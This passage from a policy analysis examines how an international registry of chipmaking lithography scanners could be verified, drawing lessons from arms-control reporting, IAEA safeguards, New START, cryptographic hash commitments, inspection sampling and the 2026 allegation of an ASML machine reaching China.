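Many of the states that don't report are poor or very small. Stohl and Bramlett class 26 of the 41 states that had not yet reported for 2024 as least developed countries, small island states or both. But France was late too, and Wezeman and Wezeman note that the United States sent the UN nothing in 2022 because of staffing problems. The United Kingdom, one of the ten largest importers of small arms in the late 2010s, reported no arms imports to the treaty for 2015 to 2021.

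A register can also cover most of a trade when few states report. Only a quarter of UN members reported to the register for 2017, but they included nine of the ten largest exporters, which had made 86% of the world's major arms exports over the previous five years. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, estimates that the register captures around 90% of the trade by volume. Only three of the ten largest importers reported. Scanner sales are even more concentrated, so the Netherlands and Japan could report almost every new machine sold outside China even if no buyer's government did. The treaty body would then have no buyers' reports to check against the sellers' reports.

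That cross-check has worked badly for weapons. Wezeman compared the 2017 reports and found 81 entries by exporters for which the importing state had also submitted a report. Only 20 matched the importer's report, even though he ignored differences in quantity of up to 25%. States had used different dates, put the same weapon in different categories, and disagreed about what counts as a transfer. The United States, for example, leaves out weapons that it leases or lends, while the borrowers often include them. Scanner reports should match much better if both sides quote the machine's registry number, but leases would still cause mismatches unless the treaty specifies who reports them.

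Some reports are incomplete. The American report for 2022 listed 44 combat aircraft delivered to seven countries, but other public records show at least 17 more, according to Wezeman and Wezeman, so the report missed over a quarter of the known total. This was probably carelessness, since the deliveries were already public. SIPRI pointed out that an earlier American report gave details of a Second World War fighter sent to a British museum but omitted larger transfers.

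States report least about the weapons they already have. The UN also invites them to report their military holdings and their purchases from domestic manufacturers, but of the 70 reports for 2022, only 12 covered holdings and 4 covered domestic purchases. This is discouraging for a scanner registry, which would mainly list holdings, and most Chinese-built machines would be domestic purchases.

### What inspectors add

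The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its parties instead agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, a commitment that is politically but not legally binding. Participation has grown from 17 reports in 1987 to a record 113 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). CBW Events (2025) had counted another 101 by 11 August 2025. But Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, list concerns about the reports' completeness and accuracy, and note that outsiders cannot read many of them. The Soviet Union took part from the start while running a huge secret biological weapons programme.

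The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and covers private industry. Companies that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts report to their national authority, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In a normal year, OPCW inspectors visit about 240 of the roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection. Of the systems compared here, this one is closest to the reporting chain a scanner registry would need.

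Even under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a legal duty to report did not guarantee that states reported on time. The United States ratified the convention in 1997 but did not declare its chemical plants until 2000. Congress took until late 1998 to pass a law requiring companies to supply the information, and officials then needed another year to write the regulations. A 45-day deadline for scanners would be realistic only if states had passed such laws before the treaty took effect.

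Baker reviewed the records of three kinds of nuclear verification: IAEA safeguards, inspections under the American-Soviet and American-Russian missile treaties, and the sensors that detect nuclear tests. The strongest widely used version of each has had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors did worse. Under the IAEA's basic agreements, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the IAEA's inspectors failed to notice. These agreements focused on declared facilities, so inspectors had little power to look elsewhere. The agency later gained wider access through the additional protocol, which most states have now accepted.

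The stronger systems have a perfect record, but they have been tested very few times. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations in each group. If there were three, a system that catches only half of all attempts would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all of them. Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons under the additional protocol, and the inspectors who exposed its undeclared activities relied partly on tips from other governments. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both agreements and could not yet rule out undeclared activities there. Baker acknowledges that the public would not know about violations that states had hidden well enough.

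The record he gives for the missile treaties also depends on what counts as a violation. He finds only one accusation of serious secret cheating, the American charge in 2014 that Russia had developed and tested a banned missile. This count leaves out an earlier dispute over missiles the Soviet Union had given to its allies.

### What states left out, and who revealed it

| Omission | Who revealed it |
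|---|---|
| Soviet SS-23 missiles in allied countries | East Germany, in 1990 |
| The Soviet biological weapons programme | A defector in 1989, then Russia's president in 1992 |
| North Korean plutonium | IAEA inspectors, in 1992 |
| Some of Libya's mustard gas and shells | A new Libyan government, in 2011 |
| Parts of Syria's chemical weapons programme | Inspectors from 2014, then a new Syrian government |

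The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their intermediate-range missiles, launchers and bases when they signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. They updated the lists every six months, and inspectors visited the bases in 1988 to check the first figures. The Soviet Union declared 239 SS-23s, a mobile missile with a range of about 500 km, and had destroyed them all by the end of 1989.

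In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that its own army had 24 SS-23 missiles. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria then acknowledged that they had some too. Moscow said that it had transferred the missiles before signing the INF Treaty and that the treaty covered only American and Soviet missiles. Washington accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith. American inspectors had visited Soviet missile bases in East Germany but had no right to enter East German ones. Bulgaria did not destroy its last SS-23s until 2002.

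East Germany's missiles alone equalled 10% of the Soviet declaration. Ten percent of the world's immersion scanners would be about 200 machines, and 13 could be enough to meet Huawei's 2026 target. A state could do what the Soviet Union did by selling or lending scanners to a country outside the treaty just before the first inventory. To prevent this, the first declaration should also list every covered machine that the state or its companies sent abroad in, say, the previous ten years.

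The conventional forces treaty had a similar problem, in addition to the dispute over naval infantry. It covered only the area west of the Urals, and before signing it in 1990 the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 tanks, artillery pieces and armoured vehicles to the east. The move was legal, but Western governments knew about it and objected, and in 1991 Moscow promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of these weapons. A global treaty on scanners would have no geographic limit, but states could still move scanners to countries that stayed outside it.

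Inspectors in Syria learned a lot about its chemical weapons without settling whether its declaration was complete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors later found traces of chemical agents at places where Syria had declared none, and the government amended its declaration many times without answering their main questions. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW's director-general said there might be more than 100 relevant sites besides the 26 Syria had declared.

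In four of the five cases, some or all of the information came from a defector or a new government. Inspectors did well when they could take samples, as in North Korea and Syria, because chemical and nuclear work leaves traces. A scanner leaves almost no traces once it has been removed. The nearest equivalent to a sample is a finished chip, which may reveal that a hidden fab exists but not where it is.

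### An inventory of private equipment

PCBs are oily chemicals that manufacturers used for decades in electrical transformers and capacitors. Under the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, states must try to find and label equipment that contains them, stop using it by 2025 and dispose of the PCBs safely by 2028. Power companies, factories and railways own much of this equipment, so governments need private owners to report it, as they would with scanners.

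In a 2022 review, Melymuk and colleagues judged that at most 30% of countries were on track to meet the 2028 deadline. They estimated that more than 10 million tonnes of material containing PCBs remained, mostly in countries that lacked the means to deal with it.

One reason is that PCBs are hard to identify. Maintenance crews have topped up many transformers with contaminated oil, so the nameplate may be wrong and somebody has to take a sample. Another is that anyone who finds PCBs in their equipment has to pay to get rid of them, which gives owners a reason not to look.

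Scanners are much easier to identify, although an upgrade can similarly make a nameplate misleading. Owners could have just as strong an incentive not to register if registration brought inspections and resale limits while staying silent brought no penalty. A treaty could change this by forbidding companies to service, insure or buy unregistered scanners. Owners would then lose more by staying out than by registering, at least where those companies obeyed the rule.

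### When a state stops reporting

New START backed its six-monthly data updates and its notifications with 18 inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications from 2011 to early 2023, or about 2,000 a year. That is more than the 1,550 reports a year estimated earlier for all EUV and immersion scanners, so the registry's volume of reports should be manageable.

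New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation and would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data, notifications and measurements from missile tests, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Better forms or more inspectors would not have prevented this, because the dispute was over the war in Ukraine. Russia kept to the limits on its forces, as Drozdenko (2026) writes in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, but the United States had to judge this from satellites and other intelligence.

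New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had declined Putin's offer to keep its central limits for another year (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026) and called for a new treaty instead (Sasipornkarn, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*, 2026). The following week, Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026). The two governments also reportedly agreed to keep talking and work on a successor, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* treats as grounds for some optimism. A promise to keep the limits is much weaker than New START because it does not restore the data or the inspections.

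If a state stopped reporting, a scanner registry would go out of date more slowly than a missile register, because scanners rarely move. If 2% change hands each year, only about 6% would have new owners after a three-year gap like New START's. New machines would be a bigger problem, because makers elsewhere could still report their sales to that state, but nobody outside it could count the scanners it built for itself.

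A registry with many members might also survive one state's departure. When Russia stopped sending data under the conventional forces treaty in 2007, NATO members kept sending Russia their data until 2011 and continued to exchange data with other parties for years afterward. New START had only two parties, so the exchange ended when both stopped. A scanner treaty could require the other members to keep reporting to the treaty body if one state suspends its reporting, though the United States and China would probably each insist on the right to stop if the other did.

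### Which cases are most like scanners

None of these systems covered equipment that was scarce, expensive and mostly in private hands, but several had some of these features.

| Case | Like scanners | Unlike scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles under New START | Few, costly and individually identified | Governments own them all |
| Chemical plants | Private owners, trade secrets, mostly civilian uses | Thousands of sites |
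| Exports of major weapons | A few sellers account for most of the trade | Reports give quantities, not serial numbers |
| Equipment with PCBs | Private owners, long lives, changes during servicing | Vast numbers of cheap items |

Which past register is the closest match depends on how many types of machine the new registry covers. EUV and immersion scanners have perhaps 30 owners, nearly all of them large companies in rich or heavily industrialised countries. The weak administration that explains many missing arms reports should therefore matter little, and a numbered list like New START's looks achievable. If the registry also covered i-line machines, there would be perhaps 250 owners, and it would start to have the problems of a PCB inventory.

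Because so few states are involved, a single absence would also do more damage. Taiwan is the most awkward case, because it is not a UN member but is home to TSMC, one of the largest owners of EUV machines. Palestine reports to the Arms Trade Treaty, which it has joined, but not to the UN Register, because it is only a UN observer. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that involves the United States, and a scanner registry would need a similar arrangement.

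Commercial interests could help a registry. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with states that have not joined, which is one reason the American chemical industry lobbied for ratification despite the paperwork and inspections. If only members in good standing could buy scanners, parts and servicing, chipmakers would have a similar reason to want their governments to report. This would work best on states that depend on ASML, and less well on China as it learns to build and maintain its own machines.

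## Who would keep the records and who could read them

Companies would report their scanners to the treaty body through a national authority, because treaties bind states, not companies. The companies, the national authority and the treaty body would each have different information and be able to check different things.

| Who | What it adds | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fab or other owner | Location, status, moves, module exchanges | Its own asset list and maintenance logs |
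| Maker or service company | Serial numbers, performance at delivery, repairs | Whether the machine its engineers find is the one it sold |
| National authority | Export licences, customs data, company ownership | Whether the companies' reports agree, and who has failed to report |
| Treaty body | Other states' reports, inspection results | Whether both ends of a cross-border sale match, and whether machines are where the records put them |

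### The nuclear model

Civil nuclear reporting already works much like this. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, sets the standard terms. Each state runs its own system to account for nuclear material. The state sends the IAEA an initial report, then reports each change within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. The IAEA builds a single inventory for the state from these reports.

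The IAEA has to make full use of the state's accounting system, but it does not have to accept the state's figures. Inspectors take their own measurements and compare the plant's records with the state's reports. The IAEA then reports its own conclusion, including how much material is unaccounted for and the margin of error. Scanners can be counted individually, so a treaty body could simply report how many each state had declared and how many of those the body could not account for.

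Inspection frequency depends partly on the quality of the state's accounting system, including how independent plant operators are of the office that keeps the accounts. The independence test would be awkward for China, where the state owns the scanner maker Aishengna. But the American government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025, so both Beijing and Washington would object.

In most of the European Union, nuclear reporting has an extra layer. Under Euratom, the European nuclear community, plant operators report to the European Commission, which has its own inspectors and reports to the IAEA. Euratom has express authority to take on safeguards obligations towards outside organisations, according to treaty recitals reproduced by Law Insider, and a European scanner authority would need the same authority. It could cover ASML, Zeiss, imec and Europe's fabs together, and would depend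 less on one company than a purely Dutch office would. The extra layer would add delay, so if reports are due within five days, companies should send them to the regional and national offices at the same time.

### What a national authority would need

The authority would need a law that requires owners, makers, service companies, dealers and warehouses to report to it, and that overrides confidentiality clauses in their contracts. It would also need the right to enter their premises with treaty inspectors and to fine companies for false reports. The same law should bar tax officials and industrial planners from seeing the reports and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests, or companies will report as little as they can.

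The staff could be small. At the rate estimated earlier, a country with 500 EUV and immersion scanners at 20 sites would receive about 330 notifications a year. At half a day each, checking them would take 165 staff-days. Escorting treaty inspectors on two three-day visits to each site, with two officials per visit, would add 240 staff-days. Sending two officials on one three-day visit of the authority's own to each site would add another 120. If each official spent 100 days a year on these tasks, the total of 525 staff-days would require five or six people, plus lawyers and computer staff. Recruiting the officials might be harder than paying them, since most people who can recognise a swapped wafer stage have worked for a company they would be checking.

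These officials would need to read companies' asset lists, maintenance logs and delivery records directly. INFCIRC/153 requires plants to keep records for at least five years, which is too short for a machine that may run for 30 years. Companies should keep a scanner's records for as long as the machine and its key modules last.

### What the records would give away

A rival who read the records of a fab with 12 immersion scanners, each rated at 275 wafers an hour, could work out that the fab can make at most about 200,000 wafers a year, assuming 7,000 hours of operation and 116 exposures per wafer. If one customer buys most of that output, the rival could also roughly estimate how many chips that customer will have to sell. From a notice that three more scanners will ship in 90 days, the rival would learn that the fab is expanding its capacity by a quarter, perhaps before investors know.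 ASML (2026) already publishes its total sales, such as 86 new and five used machines in the second quarter of 2026, but those totals don't show what each fab bought.

The records would also help an attacker. Anyone can find a large fab on a map, but the registry would also show which building has the EUV machines, which repair centre has the spare optics, and when shipments will be in transit. A saboteur could use this information to cause the damage that would take longest to repair.

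Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. So states can accept disclosures at least as sensitive as those a registry would require. But each superpower got the same information about the other in return. Taiwan would be showing China which of its buildings are most valuable, and would gain much less from seeing China's records.

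### Three forms of custody

| | Open to all parties | Treaty body only | Kept at home, hashes published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest model | New START | IAEA safeguards | A proposal for North Korea |
| Who could spot a false entry | Any member, using its own intelligence | The treaty body's staff | Inspectors, in the records they open |
| Routine matching of reports between states | Yes | Yes | Only for opened records |
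| What one leak could expose | Every state's records | Every state's records | One state's records |
| If a state leaves | Other states keep its last records | The treaty body keeps its last records | Unopened records stay secret |

False entries are hardest to sustain when all parties can read the records, because each government can check them against its own satellite images and intelligence. This arrangement suited New START, which had only two parties, who owned all the weapons covered by the treaty. In a scanner treaty, it would show every member government the expansion plans of companies that compete with its own.

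Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may not share the information a state gives it with any other state, and its own staff may see it only if their duties require it. The agency can publish only summaries, and only if the states concerned agree. A state can also ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, so that no copy leaves. The same arrangement would suit floor plans and overlay measurements in a lithography registry.

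States may find it hard to trust the institution keeping the records. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information and centralise power. A single database of the world's best scanners would also be a target for intelligence services.

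### Committing to records without handing them over

A state can keep its records at home and still prove later that it hasn't changed them. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, worked out a way to do this for North Korea, which would be reluctant to begin talks by giving the United States a list of targets. Applied to scanners, it would go roughly like this:

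1. The state writes a record for each scanner and adds a long random number. Inspectors supply another random number, which proves that the state produced the hash after receiving it.
2. The state runs each record through a hash function, a public formula that turns text of any length into a short string called a hash. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the text, or find two texts with the same hash.
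3. The state publishes the hashes and keeps the records.
4. Inspectors pick a hash, say number 417, and the state gives them that record with its random numbers.
5. Inspectors run the record through the same formula. If the state has changed even the bay number since publication, the result will not match hash 417.
6. Inspectors visit the site and look for the scanner.

Publishing one hash per scanner reveals how many scanners the state has declared. To avoid this, Philippe and colleagues combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash is left (a structure called a Merkle tree). The state publishes only this last hash. To open a record, the state gives inspectors the record and the other hashes they need to recalculate the published one, which would number at most 12 for a list of 2,350 scanners.

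Their design can also be used to check a suspicious place. They divide North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points about a mile apart and give every point an entry, though they expect only 100 to 200 real sites. The other entries record that nothing is there. If inspectors name a location, the state can prove whether it declared a site there without revealing any other entry. If it declared nothing, inspectors would visit. In a scanner treaty, inspectors who found a machine could similarly ask for the record with its serial number.

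The chance of finding false records depends on who chooses which ones to open. If 10 of a state's 200 records are false, inspectors who open and check 40 at random have about a 90% chance of picking at least one false record. Philippe and colleagues note that North Korea might prefer to choose the order in which records are opened. A state with false records would then leave them until last.

Scanner records are short and easy to guess, so each one needs a random number added before it is hashed. Suppose a spy knows the format and that there are 20 possible models, 10,000 serial numbers, 100 sites and eight statuses. A computer that tries 10 million combinations a second would get through all 160 million in 16 seconds, and the spy could work out the record from its hash. A random number of 128 bits multiplies the possibilities by about 3 × 10³⁸, which makes guessing infeasible. Each record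 needs a different number, because otherwise all the empty grid points would have the same hash and the occupied ones would stand out.

The state also has to look after these numbers, because it can't open a record without them. The system in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025), which Perry wrote with Daniil Zhukov, generates them all from one secret key. This is convenient, but a thief needs to steal only that key. The system hides each field separately, so a state could reveal a scanner's site without revealing its performance. It also links each update to the previous one and attaches a mathematical proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. The project's team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

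Hash functions can fail, as the once-standard SHA-1 did when researchers produced two different documents with the same hash. Perry's system therefore uses an American and a Russian function side by side, so a cheater would have to defeat both to swap a record unnoticed. A scanner treaty could pair an American function with China's SM3. But if a state publishes both hashes, breaking either function could expose the records, so Philippe and colleagues suggest more elaborate combinations that also protect secrecy. They also suggest hashing the records again if doubts arise about a function, which a treaty body should require before anyone has broken it.

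### What a hash cannot show

A hash shows that a record has not changed since the state hashed it, but not that the record was true in the first place. If the state left a scanner out, there is no record to open. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections and outside intelligence to find such omissions. Perry assumes that the national warhead databases are accurate, because mistakes with warheads are dangerous. Fabs also have good reasons to keep accurate asset lists, but a fab hiding a scanner could keep a second list.

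Hashing is most useful before negotiations begin, when a state has less reason to falsify its records. If the state shared a hash of its records at that point and later hid scanners during three years of talks, those scanners would still be in the hashed list, and removing them would be obvious because the list would no longer match the hash.

Companies could do this without waiting for their governments. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya proposes that TSMC publish a hash of the identifiers of all the AI chips it has made, and a new hash with each batch. TSMC would not have to reveal the identifiers or the size of the batch, and no insider could later erase chips from the record unnoticed. The blogger infers from the way the industry marks its chips that TSMC has a record of these identifiers, but TSMC has not confirmed this. The blogger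 argues that falsifying the record from the start would have required somebody to plan secret chips before governments had much reason to want them.

ASML, Nikon and Canon could publish hashes of their sales and service records now, at almost no cost. Some of those records may already be false, since EUV exports to China have been a political issue since 2019. Even so, a hash published in 2026 would be stronger evidence in a later dispute than a list produced after the accusation.

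Hashing is less suitable for running the registry afterwards, because the treaty body has to read the records to match sellers' reports with buyers' and to notice when a lens leaves one scanner and never arrives at another. The treaty body could sensibly hold each machine's identity, site, status and module numbers, while states kept floor plans and detailed performance data at home and published hashes of them. Other governments would see only national totals.

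### The makers' records as a second account

Makers would know a lot about their machines even without a treaty. Service and upgrades brought in almost 30% of ASML's sales in the second quarter of 2026, and ASML's *Our business strategy* describes engineers who keep its scanners running around the clock. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company knows where every EUV machine is and how it is running. A list ASML supplied after the American accusation showed 314 machines in operation, 26 retired and none in mainland China, according to *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉* (2026), a second-hand report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

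Gore-Langton reported ASML's argument that a machine so large and so dependent on servicing could hardly run without the company knowing. The argument is persuasive for a working EUV scanner, but not for one in crates or for modules taken from several machines. American officials never published their evidence, and ASML couldn't prove a negative. If Washington doubts the records of a company in an allied country, Beijing is unlikely to accept them without checking.

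The makers' knowledge of DUV machines is less complete, since other companies can service them. ASML's CEO, Fouquet, told a forum in November 2026 that if ASML's engineers had to leave Chinese fabs, other technicians would soon take over the repairs, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026). Fouquet has an interest in opposing such a withdrawal, because ASML would lose revenue. But if other technicians did take over, ASML would have only its older records, which would show where each scanner started but not where it went afterwards.

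China's strongest objection would be that the established makers are all in the Netherlands and Japan, two American allies. Those governments could press the makers to falsely report a scanner missing in China or to ignore one missing at home. China's own makers are no more independent, because they and their customers answer to the same government.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) suggests that neutral third parties and privacy-preserving data sharing could help with the chip industry's secrecy. For scanners, a neutral auditor could compare the makers' records with the owners' and pass on only the entries that disagree. The treaty body should treat a disagreement as a reason to visit, not as proof of cheating. A visit can clear a fab accused of having an extra scanner, but not a fab accused of selling a scanner it says it never received. In that case,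 inspectors would want the maker's delivery record, hashed before the dispute began, and papers from the shipping company and the customs offices along the route.

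## Finding out what happened to a missing machine

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's leaders that one of the company's EUV machines might be in China. ASML denied it (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*), arguing that a machine weighing about 180 tonnes, built in small numbers and needing constant servicing, could hardly move without its knowledge. In a document it had circulated in Washington, ASML stated that it can automatically detect a lost connection anywhere in its EUV fleet, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help (TechSpot, *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, 2026).

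American officials published no evidence, and it became less clear what they were alleging. Some told Bloomberg anonymously that ASML had sent China equipment specific to EUV machines, which ASML denied. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that people briefed on the claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, but some thought parts could have arrived through suppliers or other third parties. Others suspected the real complaint was about DUV machines, most of which ASML could legally sell to China.

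Sjoerdsma (2026), the Dutch trade minister, told parliament on 10 July in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that the authorities had no grounds for enforcement at that point. He would not say whether Washington had shared any evidence. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, reported that by October ASML's public argument was about the MATCH Act and DUV sales. In early December there was still no public evidence for the allegation.

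### What a registry could have shown

ASML's list covered 340 EUV machines, including the 26 it had retired. With a registry, inspectors could have visited all of them. On the earlier workload assumptions, this would have taken 325 staff-days, or a little over three weeks for five teams.

They should start with the 26 retired machines, which send ASML no data and which somebody may have falsely reported scrapped.

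How much the visits could settle depends on what was supposed to be in China.

| What might be in China | What inspectors could learn from a registry |
|---|---|
| A complete ASML machine | One of the 340 would be missing, and its record would show who had it last |
| A machine built around ASML modules | A set of optics or another key module would be missing, if modules had their own records |
| A machine built in China from Chinese parts | Nothing, unless China had declared it |
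| DUV equipment that officials took for EUV equipment | The sale, the model and the buyer |

If inspectors had found all 340 machines, they would have refuted the claim that a complete ASML machine had gone to China. China could still have had an EUV machine, and it does have a prototype. Such a prototype could be built with second-hand parts without any complete machine going missing. Registering only complete machines would therefore have settled the least likely version of the allegation and left the more plausible ones open.

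### How many machines to check

Inspectors might prefer to check only a random sample. Suppose a registry lists 300 machines, three of them are absent, and inspectors check 60. They miss all three only if every absent machine is among the 240 they don't check:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (240/300 × 239/299 × 238/298) ≈ 49%

| Machines absent, of 300 | Chance that 60 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
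|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 270 |
| 3 | 49% | 161 |
| 10 | 90% | 61 |

Sampling works well when a state has removed many machines but badly when it has removed only one. If 13 of 2,000 immersion scanners were missing, inspectors would need to check about 325 to have a 90% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only one were missing, they would need to check 1,800 for the same chance.

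Repeating the sample every year improves the odds of detection slowly. If one machine of 300 is missing and inspectors draw a fresh sample of 60 each year, they need 11 years for a 90% chance of noticing. Working through the list in rotation would reach every record within five years, but an owner would know after a visit that nobody would check that machine again for years.

Visiting a random sample of sites reduces travel, but the chance of detecting missing machines then depends on how they are spread across sites. If 300 machines are registered at 20 sites and three are missing, all from the same site, inspectors who visit four sites have only a 20% chance of discovering that any are missing.

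Inspectors should count every EUV machine. The earlier workload estimates already include a yearly check of each EUV and immersion scanner, so this adds no work. Inspectors can reasonably check only a sample of older dry machines, because one missing machine matters much less there. A full count of installed scanners is also hard to cheat, because an owner would need months to move one and show it to inspectors a second time. Owners can move crated machines between warehouses overnight, so inspectors should seal each one as they count it.

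None of these percentages applies to undeclared machines, because inspectors draw the sample from the registry.

### Why a count has no margin of error

Nuclear inspectors also compare records with what they find, but they expect the two to differ. They calculate "material unaccounted for" over a period, usually about a year:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

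Every term in the material balance is a measurement of a powder, liquid or metal, and some material sticks to pipes or leaves with the waste, so the balance is almost never exactly zero, even if nobody has diverted any. A large reprocessing plant might handle eight tonnes of plutonium a year. If it can measure that to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore ask whether a shortfall is larger than measurement error can explain, and use seals, cameras and other checks to make up for the limits of the accounts.

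Japan disclosed in 2003 that its Tokai reprocessing plant had a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium after about 25 years. Officials later attributed most of it to plutonium in the waste and to radioactive decay. Both explanations are plausible for plutonium, but neither would explain a missing scanner, which doesn't decay or get carried off in liquid waste.

If the registry lists 300 scanners and inspectors find 299, one machine is unaccounted for. The cause may be a mistake, such as entering the same scanner twice or misreading a nameplate, but people can find and correct each of those mistakes, so a treaty should not tolerate any unexplained absence. Even a 1% allowance on 2,350 EUV and immersion scanners would let 23 disappear.

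### Steps for resolving a case

When inspectors find that a machine is missing, most of the likely explanations are innocent, so they should start with the easiest checks. They should still seal the empty bay at once and ask the owner to preserve its records and camera footage. The suggested deadlines below run from the day inspectors notice the machine is missing.

1. Correct clerical errors, within 5 days. Inspectors look for duplicate entries and late notifications, and read the nameplates of nearby machines in case the scanner is simply in another bay.
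2. Compare records from outside the fab, within 20 days. The maker, service companies, shippers and customs offices report when they last dealt with the machine or its key modules. Customs data can be valuable. UNMOVIC (2006), the UN's weapons inspectorate for Iraq, judged that monitoring imports and exports had given it high confidence that dual-use goods were not going to banned programmes.
3. Interview staff, within 35 days. The useful witnesses include the people who disconnect and lift machines as well as managers. Inspectors should have the documents first so that they can test what people remember.
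4. Inspect the last known site in detail, within 50 days. Cut pipes and floor mountings can show how workers took the scanner out. The fab's process log should show which scanner exposed each wafer, so the last entry gives a date after which the machine stopped working there.
5. Request access elsewhere, within 90 days. Inspectors would visit related fabs, warehouses and repair centres, and ask other governments to check theirs. The Soviet SS-23 missiles turned up in allied countries that American inspectors had no right to search.
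6. Assign a presumption and a consequence, within 120 days.

The last deadline matches the earlier assumption about how long a cheater needs to move and reinstall an immersion scanner. But the cheater starts when the machine leaves, which may be months before anyone notices that it is missing. For an EUV or immersion machine, inspectors should begin the first four steps in the same week and treat these deadlines as the latest acceptable dates.

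### Equipment that vanished in Iraq

UN inspectors had a detailed inventory of Iraq's dual-use equipment, which had both civilian and weapons uses. A spokesman told the broadcaster RFE/RL that they had tagged thousands of items. The inspectors left in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion, and did not return to inspect. Looting began soon afterwards, and UNMOVIC, the UN inspection commission, had to follow events mostly through commercial satellite images.

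By May 2005, UNMOVIC's analysts had images of 378 of the 411 sites it had inspected in the months before the Iraq war. Its *Twenty-first quarterly report* (2005) states that 109 of them, which had held about 7,900 recorded items, had been stripped to some degree. Losses came to 85% of the machines for making missile hardware but only 9% of the fermenters and similar vessels. UNMOVIC suggested that biological sites had lost less because they were smaller and probably better guarded.

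The images showed which buildings were gone, but not where their contents went or whether undamaged buildings still held equipment. The IAEA (2004), which monitored the nuclear sites, told the Security Council that entire buildings that had housed high-precision machine tools were gone. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Missing Iraq technology raises alarm* that none of the high-quality equipment had been found by October 2004.

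Some cruder items did turn up abroad. The magazine Arms Control Today reported that UNMOVIC found engines from SA-2 missiles in photographs IAEA investigators had taken of a Rotterdam scrapyard. Staff there recalled seeing up to a dozen similar engines earlier that year and said more could have passed through unnoticed, according to Scoop's *Iraqi Missile Parts Discovered In Dutch Scrapyard*. UNMOVIC's *Nineteenth quarterly report* (2004) records the destruction of 22 engines in the Netherlands and 23 in Jordan, with one of its inspectors present. RFE/RL reported that the head of UNMOVIC had asked the Security Council what became of 326 such engines that inspectors had not had time to destroy. If the 45 destroyed engines all came from that group, 86% of the group was still missing.

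The inventory was still useful after the inspectors left. In December 2002, a team listed everything in the chemical stores at the Al Qaa Qaa weapons complex, including 23 tons of magnesium powder, which burns fiercely. When later images showed that all the store buildings had been destroyed, analysts used the list to conclude that fire might have destroyed most of the materials. Much of what was missing may therefore never have left the site.

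A dated inspection also helped with a dispute over who had taken equipment from Muthanna, Iraq's former chemical weapons plant. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the invasion, reported that all the sealed structures had been breached. It said that because of looting, it could not tell whether Iraq's government had removed equipment after 1998 or the equipment had disappeared after March 2003. But UNMOVIC had inspected the bunkers in December 2002 and found the seals intact, so anything taken from inside them after 1998 must have been taken after that inspection. For a missing scanner, the date of the last confirmed sighting would matter just as much.

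Reporting failed along with security. Iraq had to report changes to its inventory at monitored sites, but by October 2004 neither Iraq nor the United States had done so, according to Arms Control Today. That month, Iraq told the IAEA in a letter that high explosives at Al Qaa Qaa, including about 195 tonnes of HMX and 141 tonnes of RDX, had gone missing after 9 April 2003, 18 months earlier. The IAEA's director general passed the letter to the Security Council (ElBaradei, 2004). A scanner treaty should specify who must report if a government collapses or a foreign army takes control of a fab.

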